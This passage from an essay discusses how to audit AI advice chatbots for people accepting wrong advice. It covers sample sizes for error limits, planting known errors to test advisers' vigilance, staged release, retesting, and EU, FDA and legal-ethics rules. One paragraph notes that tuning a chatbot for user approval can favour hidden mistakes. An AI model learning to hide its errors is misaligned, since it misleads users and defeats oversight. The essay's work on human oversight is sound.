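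The charity could require the upper end of the 95% interval for the increase in acceptance of wrong advice to be below 5 percentage points. "No significant increase" would be a bad criterion, because a small enough study will almost never find one. The chatbot in the example would fail the 5-point test by a wide margin. Even if a chatbot's reasoning had no effect, the charity would need about 1,500 judgements of wrong advice in each group for the chatbot to have an 80% chance of passing, and more if judgements cluster by person.

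Severe errors need their own limit. If lawyers find none in 300 randomly chosen cases, the rate of severe errors by the charity's chatbot is probably below 1%, but it may not be zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 independent cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At a rate just under 1%, a service advising on 400,000 decisions could make nearly 4,000 severe errors. To show that the rate is probably below 0.1%, the lawyers would need to check about 3,000 cases and find no severe errors.

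Combined scores can hide the trade-off between accepting right and wrong advice. Palod and colleagues report an F₀.₅ score, which combines precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) with recall (the share of right answers that are accepted) and gives more weight to precision. The reported score is higher for the arguments for and against an answer (0.606) than for the full reasoning trace (0.589). However, the paper's precision of 57.9% and recall of 76.0% for the trace give a score of 0.608, so the two formats were practically tied. Precision also depends on how many of the test answers are wrong. Separate limits, with a minimum rate of accepting right advice and a maximum rate of accepting wrong advice, are easier to interpret.

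### A limited release

Recruiters with the better AI seemed to check its advice less, and short tests can't show whether people do this after months of good advice. The charity could begin by having the chatbot draft answers for its advisers. Each week, a second adviser would answer a random sample of enquiries without seeing the drafts. If the charity reviewed only the drafts that advisers had changed, as the researchers did in the LearnLM trial, it would miss any error that an adviser had believed.

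The charity could also insert a few known errors into the chatbot's drafts and record how many the advisers catch, with a safeguard to stop those drafts from reaching clients. Airport security managers similarly project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. A falling catch rate would be a warning that the advisers had become less careful, even if the chatbot had made no serious mistakes yet.

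If this stage goes well, the charity could offer the chatbot directly to a randomly chosen tenth of its clients and give the rest the usual service. Comparing the two groups would show the errors people make without the chatbot as well as the errors they accept from it. An adviser should contact the chatbot's users soon enough to correct a mistake about a deadline. The charity also needs a rule for stopping the trial and a named person with the authority to apply it.

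### Retesting after changes

An audit covers one version of a system. A new model, different instructions, a new legal database, a redesigned page or a change in the law could affect the error rate or how people respond to errors. If the charity rents its model from another company, the contract should guarantee a fixed version or advance notice of updates.

After each change to the chatbot, the charity should rerun its stored cases and have lawyers grade the answers. If the chatbot's explanations change or it makes new kinds of mistakes, the charity should also repeat the user test. The repeated test should include some of the old wrong answers to check whether users have become less careful.

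Repeated testing can create the problem it is meant to detect. A developer who keeps adjusting a chatbot until test users stop accepting its errors may improve it, or may only remove the particular errors used in the test. If the developer adjusts it until users approve of its answers, the effect is similar to training on human approval, which can favour hidden mistakes. Having experts grade the chatbot's answers on cases the developer has never seen is a partial defence.

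### What current rules require

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates certain uses of AI as "high-risk". *Article 14* of the Act requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables human overseers to remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it.

An overseer could be aware of automation bias and still accept a convincing wrong answer. Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to measure how often that happens. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but it does not say that these must cover how explanations affect users. A regulator might still interpret Article 14's standard, "effectively overseen", as requiring evidence from user tests. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods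 ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A system could pass a checklist because its overseers were warned about automation bias, then fail such an experiment.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how responsibility for automation bias is divided unevenly between the providers of AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. This division makes audits harder because a useful test needs both parties. The provider can change the model and its explanations, while a hospital using the system knows how busy its physicians are and what else they can consult.

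The Act's high-risk categories cover only part of education and law. In education, they include systems that decide admissions or evaluate what students have learned, so a tutor that only explains algebra may fall outside them. In the justice system, they cover systems intended to help judicial authorities research and apply the law, which probably excludes the charity's chatbot.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as education, according to the legal news site Mondaq. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It also says that the technical standards and official guidelines were not ready. The delay gives the people writing those standards and guidelines time to include user tests.

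#### Medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to treating explanation as the safeguard. US law does not class some software that advises health professionals as a medical device, so developers do not need FDA clearance for it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. Among other conditions, the software must be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

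FDA recommends that developers meet this condition by describing the intended patients, the information the software requires, how they developed and validated it, and what is unknown about the individual patient. It says developers may need to test usability "in some cases". The guidance is not binding, and it does not recommend comparing how often physicians accept wrong advice with and without the explanation.

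Evidence is mixed on whether an explanation provides this protection. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses no more often when they saw step-by-step reasoning than when they saw a single diagnosis, which supports the agency's approach. But planted errors seem to have misled some of the physicians in Pakistan despite their training, so a physician who can review the basis for a recommendation may not review it well.

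FDA says that professionals benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient. A conventional program can show that it compared a test result with a guideline, but a language model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects that the revised guidance does not address.

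The agency recognises that people over-rely on automated advice, particularly when they are in a hurry. It therefore does not extend the exclusion to software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, although Covington points out that the agency has not defined "time critical". Software that advises patients directly also remains a device, which makes sense because patients are less able to review the basis for a recommendation.

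According to the law firm Frier Levitt, earlier guidance expected software to offer a list of options rather than a single recommendation, and the 2026 version relaxed this. The agency now intends not to enforce its device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the list of five diagnoses did worst, although a list sounds safer because it leaves the choice to the physician. This result is a good reason to test a format before requiring it.

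#### Lawyers

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, explains how existing ethics rules apply to lawyers who use generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of a tool's abilities and limits, and must verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory because the states set the binding rules.

The opinion does give testing a role. A lawyer who has checked that a tool accurately summarizes a small set of contracts may not need to read every contract in a larger set. This is a sensible way to save time, but a small sample gives limited assurance, as the 300 cases showed. The opinion also leaves the lawyer to judge whether a summary is accurate, and does not require anyone to test whether convincing explanations make lawyers miss errors.

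#### American audit laws

The best-known American audit laws are mainly about discrimination. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent audit of some automated hiring tools to compare how often they select people of different sexes and races. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required organisations to assess the risk of discrimination from AI used in important decisions, including those about education, health care and legal services. The state postponed the act in 2025. A system could show no discrimination in either kind of review and still give every group the same persuasive false premise.

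Organisations may have a financial reason to test for such errors even where no rule requires them to. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. A warning that the chatbot can make mistakes might not protect the charity either.

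### Objections to audits

#### Cost

Expert time is likely to be the largest expense. If two lawyers each spend 15 minutes on 1,000 answers at £150 an hour, grading costs £75,000. Tests with members of the public are much cheaper, though tests with physicians or lawyers would cost far more. Palod and colleagues paid their 125 participants at most $5 each, or $625 in total, for about 1,000 judgements.

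A £75,000 audit costs about 19p per decision for a service that advises on 400,000 decisions. A charity with 2,000 enquiries a year would pay £37.50 per enquiry in the first year, which might be more than it could afford. Several charities using the same chatbot could share one audit, then each run a small test with their own clients. A low-stakes use, such as suggesting essay topics, may not justify an audit.

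#### Delay

Delay can also harm people. In the earlier example of accepted errors, a better model reduced total errors from 29,000 to 11,200 on the simplest count. If those were annual figures, waiting three months would allow about 4,450 errors that the model would have prevented.

The argument for releasing a model quickly is strong when the model is known to be better than what people would otherwise use, but nobody knows that before testing. A limited release is a reasonable compromise because some people benefit early while the organisation learns whether to expand it.

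Ibrahim and colleagues argue against waiting for future models to make so few mistakes that overreliance stops being a problem, because errors become harder to detect as models improve and their output becomes more convincing. They accept that evidence of harm so far consists largely of isolated cases, and attribute this partly to the lack of good measurements. That is plausible, but the evidence could also be limited because the harm is rare. An audit could help to settle the question for a particular system.

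#### Unrealistic tests

Test participants know that someone is studying them, see more wrong answers than real users would, and risk little money of their own. Some of these differences make people more careful than usual, and others make them less careful. The charity should not assume that its clients will accept exactly 52% of wrong answers. The gap between the two groups is more reliable because both took the test under the same conditions, but it could also change when people have a real claim at stake. The charity can check the most important results in a limited release.

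#### Audits for show

A company could choose easy cases, set generous criteria and publish only the tests it passes. Such an audit might do more harm than no audit, because it would give users a new reason to trust the system. For example, the developer of a flawed chatbot could truthfully tell clients that lawyers had tested it on 300 cases and found no severe errors.

Outside control of the cases and criteria would make an audit harder to manipulate, as would a commitment to publish the results whatever they are, including the number of earlier attempts. If a chatbot with no real improvement has a 5% chance of passing each independent test, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Someone who sees only the successful test wouldn't know about the other nine.
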